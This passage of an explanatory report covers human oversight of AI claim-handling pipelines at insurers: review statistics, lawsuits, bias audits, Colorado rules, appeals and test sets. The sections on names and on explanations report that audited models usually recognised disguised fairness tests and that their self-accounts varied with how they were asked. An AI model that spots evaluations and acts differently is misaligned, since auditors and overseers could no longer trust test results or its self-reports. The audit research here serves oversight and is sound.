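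*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also produced more false alarms. An insurer could try this cheaply by starting each review session with ten practice claims, half of them wrongly decided, and showing the adjuster the correct answer after each one.

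### A person and a model together

A review process can catch some errors and still give worse results than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between fixed options, such as whether to approve or refuse.

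Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people who saw the AI's answer reached only 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

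Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI only. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, in the 171 results that allowed this comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. But the two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

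The newer analysis found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but it calls this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The finding still suggests a sensible way to divide the work on a claim. The model could extract dates and amounts, and the adjuster could decide whether the fall caused the knee damage or aggravated an old injury, instead of both producing a complete valuation.

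These experiments measure average accuracy. Their results are a good reason not to have a person review every output, but they are not a reason to avoid reviewing a small random sample, which is mainly meant to shorten any period in which the system performs badly.

### Approval without examination

In two lawsuits against US health insurers, the plaintiffs allege that software effectively made decisions. The first, against Cigna, began in July 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna used a program called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires, as Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge rejected some of the plaintiffs' legal claims but let the case continue.

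Time per case is the simplest evidence of whether a reviewer examined each case. A doctor who signs 300 refusals in an hour spends 12 seconds on each on average, which is too little to read a medical file. An insurer that logs when each reviewer opens and closes a case can find this pattern before a plaintiff does.

The other lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. The care was rehabilitation and nursing after a hospital stay, and the plaintiffs say the tool overrode physicians' decisions. Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's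 bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an Optum spokesperson called the tool a guide to what care a patient may need.

Neither case had reached trial by August 2026. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its lawyers had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). In March, the court in the UnitedHealth case granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May, the court moved the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

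PxDx, which compares a procedure with a diagnosis, and nH Predict, which forecasts a patient's needs, are not language models. Nominal review is a problem of how people use software and is much older than ChatGPT. Language models might make it worse because they can attach a fluent reason to every refusal, although *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

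The UnitedHealth dispute is largely about how staff used a forecast. If an insurer analyzes its overrides and finds that staff almost never depart from the software's suggestion, someone should review a sample of the files without seeing the suggestion.

### The case against relying on review

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. People often cannot provide the oversight the rules require, but the rules still make a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person who approved the decision instead of the people who chose the system.

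The injury insurer could fall into this trap without bad intent. Its managers know that the model sometimes misreads handwritten letters, but they launch it anyway because an adjuster approves every refusal. The adjusters have four minutes per claim and miss most of the errors. The regulator asks fewer questions about the handwriting because a human is in the loop. The review has then made things worse, because without it the insurer might have fixed the model or kept handwritten letters out of the pipeline.

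Green concludes that an organization should have to show that its proposed oversight works before relying on it. An insurer can meet this demanding standard for many errors by measuring how many of them its reviewers catch. But if the policy wording itself is unfair, a reviewer who applies it perfectly will approve unfair refusals and still get full marks on a test based on that wording.

In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for all actions by AI agents "is unlikely to be realistic". Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider it more important to keep overall accountability. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several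 participants from banks and insurers had already wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do.

Breeden was discussing agents that trade in financial markets or buy things for consumers, where a person could not approve each action in time. An injury claim takes days or weeks, so an adjuster has time to review it. Regulators still want people involved in suitable cases. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board consulted on sound practices for AI and gave health insurance claim approval as an example where a human in the loop might be appropriate, because accuracy matters more than speed. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national supervisors to make sure bankers adequately oversee work that AI now does, including repetitive office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From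 Watchdogs* (2026).

The doubts are therefore a better argument against approving every decision than against review. Accountability can't fully replace review either. A director responsible for 100,000 claims has a strong reason to want the errors found, but someone still has to read the files to find them.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

Human review can make decisions less accurate when the model is right more often than the reviewer would be. Suppose an insurer's reviewers examine 10,000 outputs, of which 50 (0.5%) are wrong. They catch and correct 35 of the errors (70%), but they also change one in every 200 correct outputs to a wrong one, which introduces about 50 new errors. The insurer pays for 2,500 hours of review, and the total number of errors rises from 50 to about 65.

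If p is the share of wrong outputs, d the detection rate and q the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil, review reduces the number of errors only when

p × d > (1 − p) × q

With these figures, reviewers must spoil fewer than about one correct output in 284. If a better model gets 0.1% of outputs wrong, the limit falls to about one in 1,400. Switching to a better model can therefore mean that review starts making the outputs worse overall, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

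A simple safeguard is to have a second person check the changes. The reviewers in this example alter 85 outputs, so checking them all would take about 21 hours, less than 1% of the time the original reviews took. If the second person rejects most of the mistaken changes, the review becomes useful again.

This calculation doesn't account for information missing from the file, such as a second hospital visit that a claimant could tell an adjuster about. It also doesn't account for the law, which sometimes requires a person to take part regardless of whether the person or the model is more accurate.

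The Actuary Magazine's *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026) adds that a professional body can discipline an actuary but not an algorithm. It also suggests that actuaries can ask questions a model cannot answer about itself, such as whether a result is reasonable given the underlying risk. The second point is weaker now because a leading model may answer such a question well, but an actuary would still need independent evidence before relying on the answer.

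A January 2026 bulletin from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute describes a seminar where speakers suggested governing generative AI like a new employee, with hiring criteria, supervision and continued monitoring. Managers usually check a new employee's work closely and relax as the person proves reliable. Checks on a pipeline that performs well can be relaxed in the same way, but only until the supplier replaces the model. The good record then belongs to a system the insurer no longer uses, so the close checks should start again.

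### What the reviewer sees first

An adjuster who sees a reserve of $30,000 before reading the file is likely to judge whether $30,000 seems reasonable, and many wrong figures do. The insurer can avoid this by changing the order:

1. The adjuster sees the original documents without the model's output.
2. The adjuster enters a few important facts, such as each injury, the planned treatment and the total of the bills, and gives a rough range for the reserve.
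3. The software shows the model's record and highlights the differences.
4. The adjuster returns to the relevant pages, settles each difference and gives a reason.

This arrangement lets the adjuster find an error without first suspecting one. It also helps with omissions, because an adjuster who has already listed two injuries will notice if the record contains only one. The method takes longer than glancing at a finished record, so the insurer could use it only for refusals, large reserves and the random sample.

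In other reviews, the adjuster will see the model's answer from the start, so the display matters more. Durkin, head of insurance consulting at LCP, warns in *A human in the loop* that too much detail hides the important issues, while too little leaves reviewers endorsing something they can't examine. For the knee claim, a good display would show the phrase about surgery next to the image of the page it came from, with the rest of the file one click away.

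A warning about doubtful outputs may also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

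The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The approach can also fail when all three models misread the same letter, which is fairly likely because language models' errors are correlated. The adjuster will then see a green light beside a wrong answer and may check it less carefully than with no light.

Durkin proposes a display for actuarial judgments too. In reserving, the software could flag an unusual pattern in how claims have developed, offer alternative assumptions and show how each would change the result. The actuary could then concentrate on that judgment instead of reviewing a whole model. Durkin adds that actuaries must be free to challenge the options as well as choose between them. All the options may share a mistake, for example if none allows for a change in how the claims department sets case reserves.

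### Time, workload and authority to refuse

An adjuster who spends fifteen minutes on each claim could review 30 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, but only without breaks, phone calls or difficult files. A limit of 24 leaves an hour and a half for those. If the queue grows to 40 claims per adjuster and adjusters have to clear it the same day, the time per claim falls to about 11 minutes. They will probably save that time by opening fewer documents.

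Queues are likely to grow just when careful review matters most. If a hospital changes its forms, for example, confidence scores may fall and the pipeline will escalate more claims. The insurer should decide beforehand what to do when the queue reaches its limit. It can bring in trained staff from another team, stop accepting the affected claims into the pipeline, or let claims wait, though the delay burdens claimants. It should not let the software lower its escalation threshold to shorten the queue, because the claims that would then skip review are the ones most affected by the new forms.

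Reviewers also need an incentive to reject the model's decisions when necessary. Under the FSB's proposals, oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and firms should use performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. An insurer that pays reviewers a bonus for the number of claims closed encourages them to approve the model's decisions. So does software that requires one click to approve but a two-page form and a manager's signature to reject. Requiring only a short recorded reason for either choice would make them equally easy.

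The FSB suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without change, and those whose frequent overrides suggest a problem with the system. At an error rate of 0.5%, even a reviewer who catches every error will approve 100 outputs in a row about 61% of the time. A long run of approvals is therefore a reason to check time logs and test results, but not enough to accuse a reviewer of carelessness.

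### Components that people test once

Language models can write a new actuarial program in minutes, and a person may need days to review it. Durkin proposes having AI build reusable models and components instead, testing those thoroughly, and then using them within defined limits. People would still check each use of a component and any change to it.

Suppose an insurer's actuaries use 40 separate AI-written reserving programs a year, and each takes two days to review, for a total of 80 days. If one shared component replaced them, and it took ten days to test and half a day to check each of the 40 times it was used, the total would be 30 days. The insurer would also have time to test the component on duplicate invoices, missing dates and other awkward cases that a hurried reviewer would skip.

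Reusing the shared component lowers the ordinary error rate, but a fault in it can make all 40 results wrong at once, whereas faults in separate programs would be more likely to differ. An insurer that adopts Durkin's proposal should therefore use some of the 50 days it saves to calculate the total reserves independently, preferably by a method that does not use the component.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

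Durkin also asks whether actuaries who mainly review AI-generated models will gain the experience to challenge them. The same concern applies to adjusters. An adjuster who has valued a thousand knee injuries knows that a second operation is common after certain fractures. A new adjuster who has only approved the model's valuations may never learn this, and the insurer may not notice that the knowledge is missing until its experienced staff retire.

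One remedy is to have each adjuster value some claims without the model. If the share were one claim in 20, an adjuster who handles 24 a day would value about six a week this way. The insurer could also compare these valuations with the model's output to estimate how often each is wrong. New staff could value a larger share by hand in their first year, and the insurer could compare their valuations with an experienced adjuster's to judge when they are ready to review the model's work.

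### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Durkin suggests checking whether reviewers spot known errors in test cases. The insurer can place these seeded errors among ordinary cases by copying closed claims, altering the pipeline's record in the copies and adding them to the review queue. The software has to block any payment or reserve based on a copy, whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, but not which claims are tests.

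Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble those the pipeline makes. Planting a $2m reserve for a sprained wrist would make reviewers look better than they are, since a range limit would have stopped such an error before it reached them. Past mistakes that someone found by accident are a good source.

Suppose the insurer plants 50 errors and the reviewers catch 35, a detection rate of 70%. The standard error of this estimate is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 50, or about 6.5 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 83%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 56% to 81%.

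The interval is wide enough to change which claims are worth reviewing. Under the cost rule, a detection rate of 81% would justify reviewing claims above about $3,700, while a rate of 56% would justify reviewing only those above about $5,400. If reviewers caught 140 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

The results by type of error are more useful than the total. They might look like this:

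| Type of planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 15 | 14 |
| Wrong date | 15 | 12 |
| Second injury missing from the record | 10 | 4 |
| Possible surgery recorded as planned | 10 | 5 |

The reviewers caught 26 of the 30 wrong amounts and dates (87%), but only 9 of the 20 errors that required them to read and understand a letter (45%). A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for a single type of error are much less certain. For example, the reviewers caught 4 of 10 missing injuries, which is consistent with a true detection rate from 17% to 69%.

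These results suggest that general reminders to be careful would be a poor response. Reviewers already compare numbers well, so software could do some of that work and give them more time for the letters. To catch missing injuries and misread treatment plans, the insurer could have adjusters list the injuries and planned treatments before they see the model's record. Until a new test shows that this works, a second adjuster could also read the letters independently in expensive cases.

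A second reading also has to justify its cost. If two adjusters each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. The second adds 21 percentage points for another $15, which is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than about $14,300 when 0.5% of outputs are wrong, or about $1,430 when 5% are. The gain is smaller if both adjusters find the same letters hard. Planted errors may not replace the second reader, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

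Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual. If adjusters review 400 claims a week and 5% of those are planted, the test takes two and a half weeks, but reviewers meet errors about ten times as often as they normally would. Planting 1% is more realistic but takes about three months. An insurer that needs a quick answer can use the higher share, as long as it treats the result as optimistic.

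The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 14 real errors during the test and their detection rate was 70%, there were about 20 real errors in all and they missed about six. Given the confidence interval for the detection rate, they could have missed between about three and 11. This estimate assumes that the planted errors were as hard to notice as the real ones.

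After changing the process, the insurer should repeat the test with new errors, because reviewers may remember the old ones. One repeat may not be enough to tell whether the change worked. Even if the reviewers catch 43 of 50 errors the next time, up from 35, the improvement would be of borderline statistical significance. The insurer should therefore combine the results of several tests before it reduces the number of reviews.

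## Testing for unfair outcomes and handling appeals

A reviewer can catch every error in a set of claims without noticing that one group of claimants suffers more of them. Suppose a pipeline wrongly refuses 4% of claims from ethnic group A and 6% from group B. An adjuster who opens one of these refusals finds a misread letter, which looks the same whichever group the claimant belongs to. In a sample of 100 claims from each group, the adjuster would expect about four wrong refusals for group A and six for group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if 20,000 of the insurer's 100,000 yearly claims come from group B, that group receives 400 more wrong refusals a year than it would at group A's rate.

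Treatment can also be unequal even when each decision is defensible. Asking a claimant for another hospital letter is reasonable, but if claimants in group B have to send one twice as often as those in group A with similar injuries, group B waits longer for its money.

Reviewing more cases doesn't solve this. If adjusters examined every refusal and corrected 70% of the wrong ones, the rates would fall to 1.2% and 1.8%, and group B's would still be 50% higher.

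### Bias, unfair discrimination and justified differences

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. A model that sets every reserve 4% too low is biased, even if it treats all claimants alike. Discrimination concerns groups, and *From bias to black boxes* (du Preez, Bennet and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two kinds. An insurer discriminates directly if it uses a prohibited characteristic, such as race, to set a price. It discriminates indirectly if it uses a proxy, such as a postcode that reveals ethnicity, and a protected group ends up worse off.

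A difference in price is actuarially justified if it reflects a difference in expected cost. This is hard to judge when a factor both predicts cost and can act as a proxy for a trait such as gender. Smoking raises the cost of health insurance, so charging smokers more can be fair, but du Preez and colleagues point out that an insurer can also exploit the correlation between smoking and gender.

Claims are simpler in this respect. Group B's average payment may be lower because its injuries are milder, but no difference in cost justifies refusing more of its valid claims. The share of each group's valid claims that is refused is therefore a better measure of fairness than the average payment.

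Deleting a protected characteristic from the data does not prevent discrimination. du Preez and colleagues trained a model to predict drivers' gender from synthetic motor insurance data, such as age, credit score and braking. When given a random woman and a random man, the model correctly distinguished them 92% of the time. A second model, which predicted claims without using gender, wrongly predicted a claim for 18.6% of men and 15.0% of women, though some of this gap may be chance. Adjusting the model narrowed the gap but made it somewhat less accurate, and the researchers needed to know each driver's gender to make the adjustment.

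### A test procedure

An insurer can test its pipeline in five steps:

1. Choose the outcomes and the groups. Besides wrong refusals, the outcomes could include underpayments, delays, requests for more documents and referrals for suspected fraud.
2. Compare the rates between groups on real claims of similar type and severity.
3. Change only the name or the dialect in otherwise identical files, and compare the decisions.
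4. Set the threshold for action before seeing any results.
5. If a gap exceeds the threshold, find the cause, fix it, decide the affected claims again and repeat the test.

The two comparisons detect different problems. If the model misreads translated medical letters, swapping names will not reveal it, because the letter stays the same. Comparing real claims will reveal the gap in outcomes, but not whether the letters or the names caused it.

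### How many claims the comparison needs

If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of claims needed from each group is approximately

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of finding the gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For rates of 4% and 6%, the insurer needs about 1,860 claims from each group. With 300 from each, it would find the gap only about 20% of the time.

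To find wrong refusals, reviewers only need to read the files of refused claims. If the pipeline refuses 20% of the 3,720 claims, they read about 740 files, which takes 186 hours and costs about $11,000. The software should hide the claimant's name and group so that they don't influence the reviewers.

The test needs far more claims as the pipeline improves. At error rates of 0.4% and 0.6%, which are closer to the injury insurer's overall rate, it needs about 19,500 claims from each group. Few insurers could test that many claims from a small minority, so most would have to combine several years of claims or rely more on paired files.

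An insurer that tests many outcomes and groups will also get false alarms. Twenty comparisons at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average, even if the pipeline is fair. A statistical correction for the number of comparisons prevents most of these but requires a larger sample. Repeating a suspicious comparison on new claims is a simple alternative.

### Changing only the name or the dialect

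With paired files, a reviewer does not have to establish the correct decision, because otherwise identical claims should have the same outcome. Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 claims twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B, and the decision changes in 20 of them. If the name made no difference, about half the changes should go against each group. If 15 go against group B and five against group A, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The insurer should also run some unchanged files twice to measure how often the decision varies anyway.

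Testing only with names can miss bias triggered by dialect. Claim files contain phone transcripts, so an insurer should also rewrite some transcripts in another dialect while keeping every fact. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. It also cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

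### What recent experiments found

The best recent evidence on names is reassuring. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models judged job applications, credit files and emergency patients under names that signalled race and gender. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Names typical of Black applicants raised ratings by 0.047 points on a five-point scale and lowered the share of applicants shortlisted by 0.2 percentage points, a gap consistent with zero.

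Some older audits found that models penalised minority applicants, while others found that models favoured them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes one of these audits, which used 750,000 prompts on hiring and salaries and found that models favoured White female-sounding names. The newer models may be fairer, but Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 base profiles in each field and could have missed small differences, particularly in lending and triage. They also did not test insurance claims, whose files are longer and messier.

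In their study, an applicant's position in the list affected rankings about as much as any demographic factor they measured, with the first-listed applicant gaining 0.11 places. An insurer whose pipeline ranks claims in batches should therefore vary the order in which it lists them.

When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models always ranked them as equal. When the models were asked what such a request was for, their answers usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. So an insurer will learn more by submitting the two versions of a claim separately, among ordinary claims.

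In one part of the experiment, names typical of Black applicants seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but those names had been attached to weaker applications by accident. Comparing applications of similar strength reduced the gap to 0.01 points. An insurer that compares refusal rates without accounting for the type of injury could make the same mistake.

Vohra and Ravikiran also planted differences of known size to check that their method could find them. It measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but was unreliable for much smaller ones. An insurer can do the same by changing some recorded decisions in a test copy of its data. Without this check, a finding of no difference may only mean that the test was too weak to detect one.

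### When data on protected characteristics are missing

Most insurers do not record claimants' ethnicity or religion, so they cannot directly sort claims by group. Paired files avoid this problem because the insurer assigns the names itself. For real claims, the insurer can ask a sample of claimants to volunteer this information, keep the answers from anyone who decides claims, and check whether those who answered resemble those who did not. In the EU and UK, ethnicity is special category data, so the insurer needs a legal ground to collect it and probably to estimate it too.

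Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses is cheaper but makes the comparison less accurate. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and the method puts 20% of each in the wrong group. True rates of 4% and 6% would then be measured as 4.4% and 5.6%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2, and the insurer needs about 5,200 claims from each group to detect it, instead of 1,860. Errors that depend on income or neighbourhood can distort the result in less predictable ways. The insurer already knows the hospital and the language of the medical records for each claim, so it can also compare claims on these and look for faults there.

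### Colorado's rules for insurers

Colorado has tried to turn such tests into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics in any insurance practice, including claims management. It focuses on outside consumer data, such as credit scores and social media habits, and on models that use them. Using such data is unfair if they correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome that "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice". This allows price differences that reflect cost.

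The law does not require insurers to ask people for their race or other protected characteristics. It also exempts most commercial insurance, which probably includes the policy the warehouse worker's employer bought. A pipeline that reads only the claim file might not use outside consumer data, but it would if it added a credit score to estimate fraud risk.

Regulation 10-1-1, which implements the law, requires insurers that use outside data to have a risk management framework overseen by the board and to report on it every year. It first applied to life insurers, and the state extended it to private car and health insurers on 15 October 2025, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025).

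The actual test exists only as a 2023 draft for life insurance. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, an insurer would:

- estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address
- compare approval rates, allowing for age, gender, tobacco use, policy type and the amount insured
- investigate further if a gap is statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points
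- test whether each item of outside data has a different weight in the model once race is added, and correct any that does

The draft uses a similar threshold of 5% for premiums. These rules are clear enough to program, but the last step makes no allowance for small changes. Adding a variable to a statistical model nearly always changes the other weights slightly, so almost any item could fail. Debevoise objects that estimating race in this way introduces a significant error rate.

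The 5-point threshold would also be far too loose for wrong refusals, because it would allow the gap between 4% and 6%, and even one between 4% and 8.9%. For rare errors, an insurer should also limit the ratio between the rates, for example by investigating any significant relative gap above 25%.

Colorado has not yet adopted a test for unfair discrimination in insurance. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that in June 2026 the regulator reissued a bulletin excusing insurers from describing their tests in annual reports until it adopts one. Insurers must still look for unfair discrimination and correct what they find, but they have to choose their own method.

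In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly also rewrote the state's general law on automated decisions. Senate Bill 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives people a right to human review of adverse decisions, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Insurers subject to the 2021 law automatically count as compliant in their insurance business. The bill also removed earlier duties to prevent algorithmic bias, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) explains, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

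### What an explanation can honestly contain

A claimant who suspects unfair treatment will ask for the reasons. The language model can produce a fluent answer, but it generates that answer like any other text, by predicting likely words. If a foreign name influenced a refusal, the model can still write that the medical evidence was insufficient, because that wording is common in refusal letters.

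The way a question is asked can greatly change a model's account. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models about the purpose of requests that contained a disguised fairness test. The models identified the fairness test 70% of the time when choosing from a list, but 2% of the time when answering in their own words. The question was about the purpose of the request rather than the reasons for a decision, but the gap is a reason not to treat either kind of answer as a record of what happened inside the model.

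An insurer can check a stated reason by experiment. If the model refused treatment because a prescription was missing, adding one to a copy of the file should reverse the refusal. If the refusal stands, the missing prescription was not the deciding factor.

An honest explanation instead uses the facts, source pages and rule that the insurer has stored, and tells the claimant what would change the result. For a refused physiotherapy bill, it might read:

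> The policy covers physiotherapy that a doctor has prescribed. We found no prescription in the 14 pages you sent. Software read the documents first, and an adjuster then checked them. If you send us a prescription dated before your first session, we will pay the bill of $1,440. You can also ask for a different adjuster to review this decision.

The claimant can check every sentence and knows what to do next. Colorado's insurance rule has a similar aim. Debevoise reports that the state's regulator dropped a proposed duty to explain clearly how outside data affected a decision, but kept the duty to give consumers the "information necessary to take meaningful action".

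This format works when a written rule determines the outcome. If the refusal depends on a judgement, such as whether an old injury caused the pain, the adjuster should make that judgement and write the reasons. People sometimes misreport their reasons too, but an appeal reviewer can question the adjuster and check the reasons against the file.

### An appeal process

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is a good starting point for appeals, even for insurers that the 2026 law does not bind. It is close to the ICO's draft criteria on training, authority and evidence, but also states that the reviewer must not simply default to the system's output, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports. An insurer could build the following process around it:

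1. **Notice.** The decision letter explains the role of the software and how to appeal, in a language the claimant reads. Colorado's law allows 30 days for this notice after an adverse decision, but an insurer can include it in the refusal itself.
2. **A new reviewer.** Somebody who did not handle the case, and does not report to the person who did, reads the original documents and any new evidence before seeing the pipeline's record.
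3. **Power to reverse.** The reviewer can order payment without asking the claims manager for permission.
4. **Deadlines.** The insurer might allow three working days when treatment is waiting and 15 otherwise. If it misses the deadline, a senior adjuster takes over the case that day. Colorado's statute sets no deadline for the review itself.
5. **A search for similar cases.** If the appeal succeeds, the reviewer records the cause, and the insurer looks for other claims with the same fault.

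When an appeal reveals an error, finding the other cases it affected often does more good than correcting the one appealed. Suppose an insurer's pipeline misreads one hospital's new form. If only 5% of wrongly refused claimants appeal, one successful appeal suggests about 20 wrong refusals. The insurer should find every claim that used the form and decide those claims again without waiting for people to complain. During Robodebt, a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the government kept using it on everyone else.

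Appeals can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose half of the wrongly refused claimants in group A appeal, but only one in five in group B, and every appeal succeeds. The rate of uncorrected wrong refusals falls from 4% to 2% in group A but only from 6% to 4.8% in group B. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's therefore rises from 1.5 to 2.4, so the insurer should compare the groups both before and after appeals.

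### Why few appeals do not prove accuracy

A low appeal rate, which managers may cite as evidence that a pipeline works, can also occur when few wrongly refused people appeal. Suppose two insurers each refuse 10,000 claims. The first wrongly refuses 100, and 20% of those claimants appeal. The second wrongly refuses 1,000, and 2% appeal. Both receive 20 justified appeals, although the second insurer makes ten times as many errors.

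People may fail to appeal because they are ill, did not understand the letter, don't know what the policy covers or think $200 is not worth the trouble. A high success rate among appeals is also hard to interpret, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. To learn the error rate, the insurer has to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

### Decisions to reserve for people

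Even if tests show that the pipeline is fair and makes fewer mistakes than adjusters do, some people would still want a person to make certain decisions. One argument is that anyone facing a serious loss is owed a hearing from someone who can understand their situation and answer for the result. Another is that rules do not anticipate every case. A claimant who missed a deadline because their child was in hospital may need an exception, and someone with authority has to take responsibility for granting it.

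The argument against reserving these decisions for humans is that wrong decisions also harm people. If adjusters wrongly refuse 40 claims in 1,000 and the pipeline wrongly refuses 20, using adjusters denies 20 more people the money they are owed. Those claimants might reasonably prefer the correct payment to a hearing. Human decision-makers can also be prejudiced, inconsistent and slow. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor calls Colorado's right to human review counterproductive for fair lending, presumably because staff who can make exceptions may make them more readily for some applicants than for others.

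Colorado's health insurance rule is a partial compromise. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025), in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, quote its requirement that a healthcare provider be "ultimately responsible" when such models inform a decision to deny or modify treatment. The requirement does not apply to approvals. Alvarez and colleagues describe the rule as requiring a human in the loop, but a provider can be responsible for a refusal without having read the file.

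The case for involving a person is strongest when a decision requires discretion or assigns blame, such as granting an exception or accusing a claimant of fraud. A claimant accused of fraud should be able to answer the accusation before someone who can be persuaded. The case is weakest for tasks like adding up physiotherapy bills, where the claimant mainly needs the right total. For most refusals between these extremes, an insurer could let the pipeline decide where the law allows and offer a prompt hearing to anyone who wants one, as long as it also checks refusals where the claimant doesn't request a hearing.

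## Releasing, monitoring and stopping the pipeline

An appeal corrects a decision after it has harmed someone. An insurer can prevent many wrong decisions by testing the pipeline before release, and can limit the damage from others by noticing a fault early and stopping payments.

### Building the test set

The injury insurer can start by testing the pipeline on closed claims, because it already has their documents and knows how they ended. A random selection would contain too few of the claims where errors do the most harm. If amputations, head injuries and other rare, costly claims make up 2% of the total, a random 1,000 claims will include about 20 of them. A pipeline that gets 5% of such claims wrong would have a 36% chance of making no errors on those 20. The insurer could instead test the pipeline on 300 of these rare, costly claims and 700 ordinary ones.

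It then has to weight the results by each group's share of real claims. Suppose the pipeline gets 15 of the 300 wrong (5%) and 3 of the 700 ordinary claims wrong (0.43%). The error rate on the whole test set is 1.8%, but ordinary claims are 98% of the business, so the expected error rate is about 0.5% (0.98 × 0.43% + 0.02 × 5%). Whoever approves the release should see the 5% as well as the weighted average.

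Closed files contain letters that arrived after the first decision, so the insurer has to remove everything the pipeline would not have had at that point. Otherwise the model could read the final surgery bill while estimating the cost of surgery. The recorded outcome can also be wrong, so two adjusters should work out the correct answer from the documents. At fifteen minutes per claim each, this takes 500 hours and costs about $30,000.

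Gen Re calls such a collection a "golden dataset" and recommends keeping it to retest the system as it changes. It also suggests adding edge cases and deliberately misleading descriptions. For the injury pipeline, these could include a letter about the wrong patient or a bill with two different totals.

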